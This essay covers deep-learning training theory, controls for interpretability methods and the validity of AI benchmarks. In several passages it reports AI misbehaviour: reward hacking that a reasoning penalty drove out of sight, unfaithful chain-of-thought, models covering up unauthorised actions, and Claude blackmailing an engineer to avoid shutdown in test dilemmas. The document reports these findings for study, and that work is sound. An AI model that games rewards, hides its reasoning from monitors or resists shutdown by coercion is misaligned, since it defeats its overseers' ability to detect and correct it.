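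Networks might generalise because researchers restrain training, for example by penalising large weights. The 2016 experiments found that such restraints can help but are "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" to control the gap between training and test error. Generalisation must therefore also depend on the data and on which of the many possible solutions gradient descent tends to find. Simon and colleagues think that training favours simple solutions when the data allow them, but accept that nobody has explained in detail how.

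The case for held-out tests never depended on knowing why a network generalises, so the failure of the older account doesn't affect it. But researchers lost the hope of getting a useful guarantee from a network's size and training score alone.

### Predicting the error of a larger network

The most useful regularities in training came from measurement. When developers make a language model larger, its average error on new text falls along a smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law. They measure the error as a loss. For each word or piece of a word, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next, so a confident correct prediction has a loss near 0. A common form of the law is:

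L(N) = E + A / N^α

N is the number of weights and L is the average loss. E is the loss that would remain however large the network became. Developers estimate E, A and α from smaller networks. Similar laws hold for the amount of data and computation.

Suppose developers train three small models and get the losses in the first three rows below. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Each tenfold increase in size lowers the loss by half as much as the one before, which fits E = 1.7, A = 256 and α = 0.301.

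| Weights | Loss | Loss above 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3.70 | 2.00 |
| 100 million | 2.70 | 1.00 |
| 1 billion | 2.20 | 0.50 |
| 10 billion (predicted) | 1.95 | 0.25 |

The law predicts a loss of 1.95 for a model with 10 billion weights before anyone has trained it. At that loss, the model would typically give the right next piece of text a probability of about 14%, compared with 11% for the model with a billion weights.

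The law describes a pattern but doesn't explain it. Simon and colleagues write that nobody yet knows why the loss follows this kind of curve or what determines α. Many theorists look for the answer in the structure of the data, while others suspect that the architecture and training rule matter too. So developers have to refit the curve when they change the design, and they have little warning of where it might stop holding.

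### Carrying settings from small networks to large ones

Theory has helped more directly with choosing settings. Developers can try dozens of step sizes on a small model, but doing that on a large one would take too much computing, and the best step size for a narrow network is usually too large for a wide one.

A single unit shows roughly why wider networks may need smaller training steps. Suppose it has 100 inputs, each equal to 1, and a training step raises all its weights by 0.001. The unit's total rises by 0.1. With 10,000 inputs, the same weight change raises the total by 10, which could disrupt what the next layer has learned. Dividing the step size by 100 brings the change back to 0.1.

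Theorists worked out how the step size and starting weights should change with a network's width by studying infinitely wide networks. Simon and colleagues report that every way of scaling these settings leads to one of two kinds of behaviour, unless it makes training explode or achieve nothing. In one, the hidden layers barely change and the network learns through tiny adjustments that add up at the output. In the other, the hidden layers learn new features of the data, which most tasks need. The "maximal update parameterisation" produces the second kind. With it, the best step size stays almost the same as a network gets wider, so developers can find it on a small model and use it on a large one.

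Theorists derived this rule from the mathematics of training, and experiments then confirmed it, which is unusual in deep learning. It does for step sizes roughly what V/ND did for propellers. But the mathematics describes infinitely wide networks and doesn't fully explain why the rule works so well at the widths people use. Researchers have extended the rule to deeper networks but are still working out how to treat other ways of making a model larger.

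### The case for a science of training

Simon and colleagues use such results in their April 2026 paper to argue that a theory of training is on its way, and they propose calling it "learning mechanics". They point out that developers can record every weight and gradient, so the main obstacle is the complexity of training rather than lack of access to it. They also want theorists to state openly where the theory stops applying.

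Some of theorists' best evidence comes from simplified networks that they can solve exactly. If the hidden layers barely change during training, for example, they can accurately predict the average error on new examples from the network's design and the data. But such networks don't learn features, and calculations based on them often greatly overestimate how much data a real network needs. Other evidence comes from full-sized systems. Image generators with quite different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, which suggests that the details of the design matter less than one might expect.

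The paper makes a good case that training has regularities that people can discover. Its case that a single theory will connect them is weaker, because each solvable case leaves out something important and most of the laws measured on real systems lack explanations. Developers still work mostly by trial and error, but their choice of step size is less "unguided", to use Chapman's word, than it was ten years ago.

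### What a theory of training would add to trust

A better theory would help hospitals know which changes matter when a developer updates a medical system. We already know that, in plain gradient descent on mini-batches, doubling both the step size and the mini-batch size makes training follow nearly the same path in half as many steps. A theory with many rules like this could identify changes that are probably harmless. It could also reveal a problem in training if a new model's loss was far from the predicted value.

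But a model can match its predicted average loss exactly and still fail in the cases that matter most. Suppose one in every 100,000 word pieces in the test text is a drug dose, and an update raises the loss on doses from 1 to 11. The probability that the model gives to the correct dose falls from about 37% to less than 0.002%. The average loss rises by only 0.0001, which a tiny improvement on ordinary words would cancel out. The hospital would have to test doses separately to find the problem.

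Theorists may eventually predict more than a single average. They have shown that networks without activation functions learn the strongest patterns in the data first and the weaker ones later, and experiments suggest that ordinary networks learn in a similar order. If theorists could make this precise for language models, developers would know to expect more mistakes on requests that depend on rare or weak patterns, and could test those more heavily. This would partly answer Chapman's complaint that users can't learn from research on training what the trained system will do. But applying the theory to a particular request would require knowing which patterns the model relies on to answer it. Two questions about doses may look alike to a doctor but depend on quite different patterns in the model, and finding that out requires an account of how the model works internally.

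## Testing explanations of what a trained model does inside

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network computes, to replace stories about it with an account of its mechanism. They can read and change any number inside the network, which nobody can do with a brain. But a large network contains billions of numbers, and anyone who searches that many for a pattern will probably find one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. It can do so only if it is correct, and an account of a network's mechanism can be as much a myth as talk about neurons.

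### A dead salmon and a random network

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed related to the photographs. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small blocks, and the readings from each are noisy. If researchers test 1,000 blocks against a threshold that noise passes one time in 20, about 50 will pass by chance. Correcting for the number of tests removes the apparent link between the salmon's brain activity and the photographs.

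*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from AI research and adds a small one. Researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of the language model BERT whose weights were all random, so it had learned nothing. Some of its internal numbers still correlated with whether the review was favourable, and a simple program trained on those numbers could predict this better than chance.

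The usual statistical correction removes the correlations, but the program's success is harder to dismiss. A random network scrambles its input without destroying it, so its internal numbers still depend on which words were in the sentence. The program can learn to associate the numbers produced by "awful" with negative sentiment. It is using real information about the sentence, even though the network did nothing to work out the sentiment.

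The best control is to run the same method on a network with the same design but random weights. If the method gives an equally convincing explanation of the random network, its explanation of the trained network can't be evidence of anything that network learned.

### Maps of the important pixels

A saliency map is a picture meant to show which parts of an image led a network to its answer. The simplest kind calculates how quickly the score for a label changes as each pixel changes, which is called the gradient, and shows the pixels with the most effect as the brightest. If a network labels a photograph "bird" and the bright pixels trace the bird, the map looks like good evidence that the network relied on the bird and not on the branch it is sitting on.

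In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several kinds of saliency map by replacing the network's trained weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, from the last layer to the first. The plain gradient maps changed, as they should. But guided backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network and gives cleaner pictures, produced nearly the same map throughout. Its maps also looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using a trained network.

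Some other maps changed numerically but still looked right. One method multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's brightness. In an image of a white digit on a black background, the black pixels equal zero, so the product is zero whatever the weights are. The digit's outline therefore shows up even when the network's weights are random, and someone judging the map by eye could easily take it for an explanation.

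The team also trained networks on images with randomly shuffled labels. The networks memorised nearly all the labels, as in the 2016 experiments with random labels, yet guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten 0 as relevant. Adebayo and colleagues point out that if a map stays the same after somebody assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it can't have explained how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

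Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images could have caused some of these failures. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a correct map should highlight it, and a random network's map might highlight it too. They designed tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, each image showed two things side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. For a network trained on this task, guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso alone, while for a random network it highlighted both.

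So guided backpropagation can depend on the network, and the 2018 test was too harsh on the method. But the objection does little to show that the original maps are useful. If a map of a handwritten 0 looks the same for a trained network and a random one, it may be correct, but nobody can tell from it which network they have. Yona and Greenfeld also think the modified test may be so easy to pass that it doesn't help anyone choose between methods.

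### Whether the probe or the model holds the information

Another way to study a network is to train a small program, called a probe, to predict something from the network's internal numbers. A researcher might take the numbers that a language model computes for each word and train a probe to classify the word as a noun, a verb or something else. Even if the probe is right 97% of the time, this doesn't establish that the language model has learned grammar, because the probe is also trained and may have learned the grammar on its own.

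In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to tell. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 that the real task used. "Dog" might always count as a preposition, for instance. No language model could have learned these tags, so a probe can only get them right by memorising which word has which tag. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the scores on real and random tags the probe's selectivity. They tested several probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

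| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (weighted sums only) | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes score almost the same on real tags. But the one with 1,000 hidden units does nearly as well on nonsense tags, so its 97.3% on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo.

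The control can also change a conclusion about the model. Linear probes scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, which suggests that the first layer represents grammar better. But selectivity was lower on the first layer, 26.0 against 31.4. The first layer may make it easier to tell words apart, which helps a probe that memorises.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for not resembling language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in a control task it keeps one tag everywhere, so the ideal probe would simply memorise each word's tag. The paper proposes a different control, but Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, found that the two approaches mostly favour the same probes.

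In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the probe is the language model itself, given a specially trained prompt. It got 74% of the random tags right, about 20 points below its score on real ones, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison. Another test in the paper had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The researchers came to doubt that success on random tags must come entirely from the probe. A low selectivity score is therefore a reason to run more tests, but it doesn't prove that the model lacks the information.

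### Changing a component and predicting the result

Even a very selective probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it. Suppose the small "exclusive or" network from the first section had a third hidden unit that copied the first input but had an outgoing weight of zero. A probe could read the first input perfectly from this unit, but the unit would have no effect on the network's output.

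To find out what a component contributes, researchers change it and see whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. In the original network, the second hidden unit is active only when both inputs are 1, and the network subtracts twice the unit's value from the total. A natural explanation is that this unit cancels the answer when both inputs are 1. If so, forcing it to zero should change the output for two ones from 0 to 2 and leave the other three outputs unchanged, and it does.

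Units in large networks rarely have such a clear function, and a single unit may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for "features", patterns of activity across many units that may each represent one concept. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the activity in a layer as a sum of a few patterns from a very long list. Researchers then read the texts in which a pattern is strongest and name it, for example, "Texas". A circuit is a set of features and the connections through which they affect one another.

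Feature names such as "Texas" are the kind that McDermott warned about. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, sparse autoencoders find apparently meaningful features even in language models with random weights. A name should count as a guess until somebody has tested what the feature does.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic ran a good test of such a guess. Their model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, correctly answered "Austin" when asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The team found features that seemed to represent Texas as a step between Dallas and Austin. If that account was right, replacing them with the features for California should make the model answer "Sacramento", and it did. This is far better evidence than a plausible label, because it is not obvious why a wrong account would predict that particular city.

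But the team's method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It used a simplified stand-in for the model, built from features, which gave the same output as the real model in about half of cases. When the team studied a particular prompt, they added a correction to make the stand-in match the real model, but the method did not explain what the correction contained.

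Simple methods also did surprisingly well in comparisons from that year. Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues built a benchmark called AxBench, partly to compare ways of making a model write about a chosen concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and changing features found by sparse autoencoders was not competitive. A good way to detect a concept inside the model was to average the model's activity over texts that contain the concept and subtract the average over texts that don't. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful requests, but an ordinary linear probe did better, particularly on kinds of request it hadn't been trained on.

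That December the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues) a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" towards solving specific safety problems and measuring the results. Features may still be real, and a researcher may learn something from one that a prompt can't reveal, such as the intermediate step through Texas. But if the purpose is to control or monitor a model, an elaborate account needs to beat the simple baseline, just as a new pruning method does.

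More recent work has improved the tools. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether changing it will steer the model's behaviour. Anthropic's "Jacobian lens" uses gradients to estimate which concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The original lens averaged over many positions in many texts, including some with very noisy gradients. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), also in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar patterns of activity and mostly ignoring the groups that gave poor readings. Their version was better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they call the result preliminary.

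Experiments that change a component can mislead, as ablations of a training method can, because another part of the network may compensate for a deleted one. Several incompatible accounts may also fit the same behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites exhaustive searches of toy networks that found many such accounts, including for random networks. When two accounts fit equally well, the most useful experiment is one for which they predict different results. Researchers who consider only one account may never think to run it.

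### Taking a model's own explanation at its word

Asking the model how it reached its answer would be much easier. Lindsey's team tried this with the sum 36 + 59. Inside the model they found two routes working at once, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other working out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had presumably learned this explanation from texts like schoolbooks, which teach addition that way. The answer was right and the method it described was correct, but the description didn't match what the team had found inside.

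Reasoning that a model writes before answering is more likely to be informative, because the model can use that text to produce its answer. But the reasoning can still leave out what determined the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Conmy and colleagues (2025) asked models questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Models sometimes answered yes to both, giving a plausible argument each time. The researchers found preliminary evidence that the models were already inclined towards yes or no and then produced arguments to fit.

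This happened in up to 13% of cases for one of the models tested, but in only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The test detects only one way for reasoning to go wrong, so a model that consistently gives the same wrong reason would pass it.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a case at Google involving reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. For instance, a programming model might write code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Google penalized reward hacking, but in one training run it accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well, and openly discussed hacking fell by 61%.

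The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, though someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working very well. According to Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the 61% refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared in the reasoning, and signs of hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26% over the same period.

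If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. By a rough calculation from these figures, unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and mentioned ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. The model would then have hacked more than before while becoming much less likely to use the incriminating words when it did.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. That makes it much more likely that the penalty caused the drop. The run was small and wasn't part of training any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

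At the start of the run, the model mentioned nearly nine in ten of its hacks in its reasoning, so the reasoning was quite good evidence. It became less reliable because training rewarded the model for how the reasoning looked. Google could tell because it also checked the solutions, so it could measure hacking without relying on the model's description. The same could happen with probes and features. If developers train a model until a probe stops detecting deception, they may get a more honest model, or one whose deception the probe can't detect.

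### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed mainly to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (3 December 2026) announced that the team now concentrates more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text have been more successful, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them in production. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

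One reason for the change is that written reasoning may be getting less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what led to this behaviour, and the model's own description may not be enough.

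A translation of a model's internal activity into text is also an explanation in words, so it needs the same kinds of controls. Researchers can check whether the translation changes when they alter the activity, and whether random numbers produce an equally fluent translation.

There is a case for optimism, since many useful questions can be answered without a complete account of the model. An investigator can find out whether a model recognised that it was being tested without knowing how it does addition. Experiments are also far easier than in neuroscience, because researchers can copy a model exactly and run it a thousand times with a single change. Randomising its weights takes almost no effort. The field's worst mistakes came from skipping controls that were already available, and researchers now know to use them.

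There is also a strong case that the accounts will always be partial. Chapman suspects that image classifiers work by checking for a vast number of simple patterns. If language models are similar, researchers might easily understand any one pattern but be unable to take in the whole list. Any summary short enough for a person to read would omit most of the patterns, and the missing ones might matter in the unusual cases that worry a hospital. Other AI systems could search a much longer account, and Barez and colleagues list automation among the field's main research directions, but someone would then have to test the systems doing the searching.

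Partial explanations of a model are better for finding problems than for ruling them out. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned (pursues aims its developers didn't intend), "but failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). Finding a feature that reliably causes a model to deceive people is a good reason not to release the model. If a search finds no such feature, the model may be honest, or the feature may be in a part of the model that nobody has explained. Nanda doesn't expect any current line of research to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligent AI, but he thinks that making earlier systems safer would justify the work.

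## Testing whether a score measures the claimed ability

Nobody can yet determine a model's abilities by examining its internal workings, so people judge most AI systems by their test scores. A hospital might hear that a system answered 90% of the questions on a medical licensing exam and conclude that it can advise patients. Chapman complained in 2018 that a typical paper stops at "Z% correct". Concluding that "the system can do X" takes a further argument, which is easy to get wrong. Psychologists have worked on the same problem for decades, because they test things like personality that they can't observe directly. They use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what people say it measures.

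### From a score to a claim

It helps to write out the full claim first. "It can advise patients" doesn't specify which patients, whether a doctor checks the advice, or how many mistakes are too many. A more useful claim is that the system can read an adult's typed description of their symptoms and correctly decide, in at least 95 of 100 cases, whether they need to see a doctor that day. The exam is a poor test of this claim because examiners include the relevant facts in each question, whereas patients often leave out the most important one.

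The next step is to list the other ways in which the system could have got its score. These four are common:

| Rival explanation | How it produces a high score | A test that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | The system relies on a feature that gives right answers on the test but is not what the task is about | Change that feature and nothing else |
| Leaked test items | The training data contained the questions or close copies of them | Write new questions of the same kind and difficulty |
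| Help from the test setup | Software or instructions around the model do part of the work | Run the same model in the setup that its users will have |
| Selective reporting | The developer tries many tests or settings and publishes the best result | Choose the test and settings in advance and publish everything |

The last step is to run a test for which the claim and the rival explanation predict different results. Lindsey's team did this to test an account of a model's mechanism when they replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California. If the score holds up, the claim is better supported, although someone may later think of another rival explanation.

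### Asthma, ink and bedrooms

The best-known shortcut in medicine comes from a University of Pittsburgh Medical Center project that the machine-learning researcher Rich Caruana and his colleagues described in 2015. According to Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* (2016), the team wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would develop severe complications, so that the hospital could treat low-risk patients as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but another method produced rules that people could read. One rule was to send home patients who also had asthma, though doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous.

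The rule described the records correctly. The hospital's policy was to put pneumonia patients with asthma into intensive care, which worked so well that they rarely developed severe complications. Suppose 5% developed them in intensive care, but 20% would have at home. A model that puts their risk at 5% will match new records from the same hospital, so it will score well on a held-out test. But the hospital wants to know the risk of sending these patients home, which is four times the model's estimate.

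Caruana and his colleagues concluded that if the rules had picked this up, "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too". They inferred this from the rules, not from examining the networks, but it is very likely, since the networks fitted the same records better. They could have checked without looking inside the networks, by changing only the asthma entry in a patient's record and seeing whether the predicted risk fell. Somebody would have had to think of asthma first, or else test every entry in turn and show a doctor the results. Testing every entry is practical for a form with a few dozen of them, but not for a chatbot that accepts any text.

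Julia Winkler and colleagues ran a test like this in 2019 on a network that detects skin cancer. Doctors often draw on the skin around a mole that worries them, so in many collections of photographs, ink appears more often with cancer. The researchers gave the network pictures of the same moles with and without ink. It correctly cleared 84% of the harmless moles without ink but only 46% with it, so the ink must have caused the drop.

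A shortcut doesn't always matter. Dhruv Batra's group at Virginia Tech studied a network that answered questions about pictures by looking at one small patch at a time. According to Nautilus, it was about as accurate as the best human participants. But when asked whether a window had drapes, it looked for a bed near the bottom of the picture and stopped if it found one. The windows with drapes in its training pictures were apparently mostly in bedrooms. A landlord sorting pictures of similar homes might never notice a problem, but someone using the network to check that every bedroom had drapes would get useless answers.

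### A story about tanks

Critics of neural networks often illustrate shortcuts with a story in which the US Army trains a network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network scores perfectly, but somebody then notices that it has learned to recognise the weather, because all the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones.

The writer Gwern Branwen searched for the source of this story and concluded in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that it probably never happened. Branwen collected versions going back to 1992, along with two anecdotes from the 1960s, and they contradict one another. Depending on the version, the network distinguishes tanks from empty forest, American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood, and it relies on clouds, the angle of the shadows, or how the film was developed. Branwen thinks the story probably began when the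 computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked a question about some early research at a conference in the 1960s. The researchers had apparently chosen their photographs carefully enough to avoid the problem.

The versions even disagree about the moral. In some, the network fails as soon as the researchers try it on photographs they had kept back, so an ordinary held-out test catches the mistake. In the version that Yudkowsky told in 2008, the network passes that test and fails only when the Pentagon takes its own photographs, so the held-out test is no help. (Yudkowsky did say that he had never found an original source.)

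Experts have passed the story on too. Marvin Minsky told it as fact in 2011. Tomaso Poggio told a version with Russian tanks to the New York Times in 2017, for an article about Wang and Kosinski's attempt to guess sexual orientation from photographs. A newer story, about a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, has a real source, but people often leave out that the researchers made the network bad on purpose, to see whether people would notice the problem when shown an explanation of its answers.

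Branwen accepts that shortcuts are real but thinks the tank story exaggerates how much they matter, and suggests using documented examples instead. The tank story that some critics repeat is a myth, and the ink on the moles is a better example because anyone can look up how many moles the network got wrong.

### Fifty networks with the same score

Networks trained on the same photographs, in which ink and cancer go together, may not all make the same mistake. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that networks can also go wrong in different ways after identical training. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on the held-out test. Such models may behave quite differently outside that test.

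Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. At the start, the number of cases grows at a daily rate of β − 1/D, where β is the number of people each infected person infects per day and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Suppose the early case counts show a rate of 0.1. A β of 0.2 with a D of 10 fits this rate, and so does a β of 0.6 with a D of 2. Testing the forecast on more early case counts won't show which pair is right. Yet in the standard model of an epidemic, about 15% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and about 1.5% with the second.

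Nobody can write down the alternatives for a large network in this way, so the researchers produced some by experiment:

1. They trained the same network many times on the same data, changing only something arbitrary. Usually this was the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights.
2. They confirmed that the copies did about equally well on the ordinary held-out test.
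3. They gave every copy a stress test, which checks behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't cover. A stress test might compare groups of patients, use pictures from a new camera, or change one detail of an example, as with the ink.
4. They compared how much the copies differed on the two tests. If they differ much more on the stress test, the ordinary score doesn't determine how a copy will behave there.

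In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image network. On the ordinary test, the copies averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's score on the ordinary test barely predicted its score on the pixelated pictures. A larger network trained on far more pictures averaged 86.2% on the ordinary test and 55.5% on the pixelated pictures. It was clearly more robust, but its copies' scores still varied about nine times as much on the pixelated pictures as on the ordinary ones.

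Distribution shift is the main problem with pixelated pictures, because the fall from 76% to 20% affected every copy and was much larger than the differences between copies. Those differences matter more when average performance is good enough for use. The team trained ten copies of a network that looks for eye disease in diabetic patients, and their performance varied more on pictures from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. Ten copies of a network for skin conditions varied in how well they did on different skin types, though chance could explain the variation for most skin types.

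A hospital should therefore stress-test the exact copy it plans to use. If the developer retrains the network, the hospital should repeat the tests, even if the ordinary score hasn't changed. Differences between copies can also help, because a developer can sometimes train several and pick one that passes the stress tests without losing accuracy on the ordinary test.

### What 445 benchmarks measure

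Many benchmarks for language models are meant to measure abilities such as "reasoning", which are harder to test than recognising a mole because people define them in different ways. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) recruited 29 experts to review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The reviewers recorded which ability each benchmark was meant to measure, what the models had to do, how they were scored and what the benchmark's designers concluded.

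About 78% of the articles defined the ability being tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query. Only 53% of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured the claimed ability, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately. A benchmark can be good even if its designers never explained why, but readers then have to work out for themselves what a high score means.

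To supply the evidence, designers can check whether a test's scores agree with those from other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and differ from those from tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If models' scores on a reasoning test rise and fall with their scores on a vocabulary test, but not with those on other reasoning tests, the first test probably measures vocabulary. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both checks to 56 benchmarks.

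Designers can also choose questions that represent the whole range of cases. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model could do well on it and still make mistakes with larger numbers.

Bean and colleagues' main worked example is GSM8K, a popular set of primary-school-level arithmetic word problems that its designers recommended for studying "informal reasoning". They judge it to be a generally valid test of such problems, but are less sure how well it measures reasoning in general, since a model also needs to read well and calculate correctly. The designers let their own model use a calculator, but this wasn't part of the benchmark, so other teams could get different scores just by testing differently.

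### When the answers leak

GSM8K has been public since 2021, so models may have seen its questions during training. This is called contamination, and it can happen even when developers try to be fair, because they train on huge amounts of text from the web, where people post benchmark questions. The conclusion in *train test split* that it is very hard to overfit to a test set applies to teams that tune their systems against the scores, not to models that have already seen the answers.

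One way to check whether a model has memorised a test is to give it new questions of the same kind. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote about a thousand questions in the style of the GSM8K maths test and gave them to many models. Some models scored noticeably lower than on the original questions, which suggests that they had partly memorised the originals. But the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets, so their high scores on the originals probably reflected real ability. If test questions have leaked into a model's training data, that is a reason to test it again, but the leak alone doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

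Designers can also keep questions secret from the start. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers of the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks report the top scores only for hidden puzzles. This removes most of the worry about leaks, but the score can still depend heavily on the setup.

### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player must explore, work out the aim and plan how to achieve it in few moves. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

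ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report on the model's predecessor, which had scored 99.9% and 62.7% in September, explains the two setups. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that the model can keep using them. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the official setup, which The Decoder attributes to losing its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official setup. With the two settings turned on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels.

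The adapted setup therefore helps the model a great deal with memory but gives it no hints about the games. The September results support this reading. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% with the adapted setup at every level of reasoning effort, including none, while its best score with the standard setup was 62.7%. Leaked games can't explain the gap, because the model played the same hidden games in both setups.

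The 100% score supports the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra can work out unfamiliar games of this kind when it has the memory features OpenAI built for it. This is the relevant score for customers who will use those features. It is arguably also the fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move. The 70.3% score supports a claim about how the model does with a minimal setup that is the same for every company's models, so it is better for comparing models. ARC Prize also thinks that a future general AI should be able to manage with its own notes.

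A reader needs both numbers but may see only one. The opening of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" and doesn't mention the 62.7%. The 99.9% was also the best of six results for different levels of effort. The other five were nearly as high, so reporting only the best hardly matters here, but a reader can tell only because ARC Prize published all six.

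Neither number shows that the model can work out what to do in general. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and it doesn't regard the result as proof of general intelligence. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles with "what did the user want me to do". This is his judgement, based partly on other users' comments, and nobody has measured it the way performance on the games was measured. If he is right, testing whether a model can find the aim of a game gives little information about whether it can find the aim of a person, even though the two abilities sound alike.

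### Training on cases like the test

A model can also score well because its developers trained it on cases much like those in the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas where a model could reach its goal by doing something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 did something of this kind in 22% of cases, averaged over three such tests.

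The team first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well, but this only reduced the rate of bad behaviour to 15%. Training on examples in which the AI also reasoned carefully about its values reduced it to about 3%, and adding more of these examples reduced it to about 1%. But the training did not reduce bad behaviour on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations, so someone who looked only at the first tests would have wrongly thought that the problem was nearly solved. The researchers call this kind of training risky because it makes bad behaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer overall.

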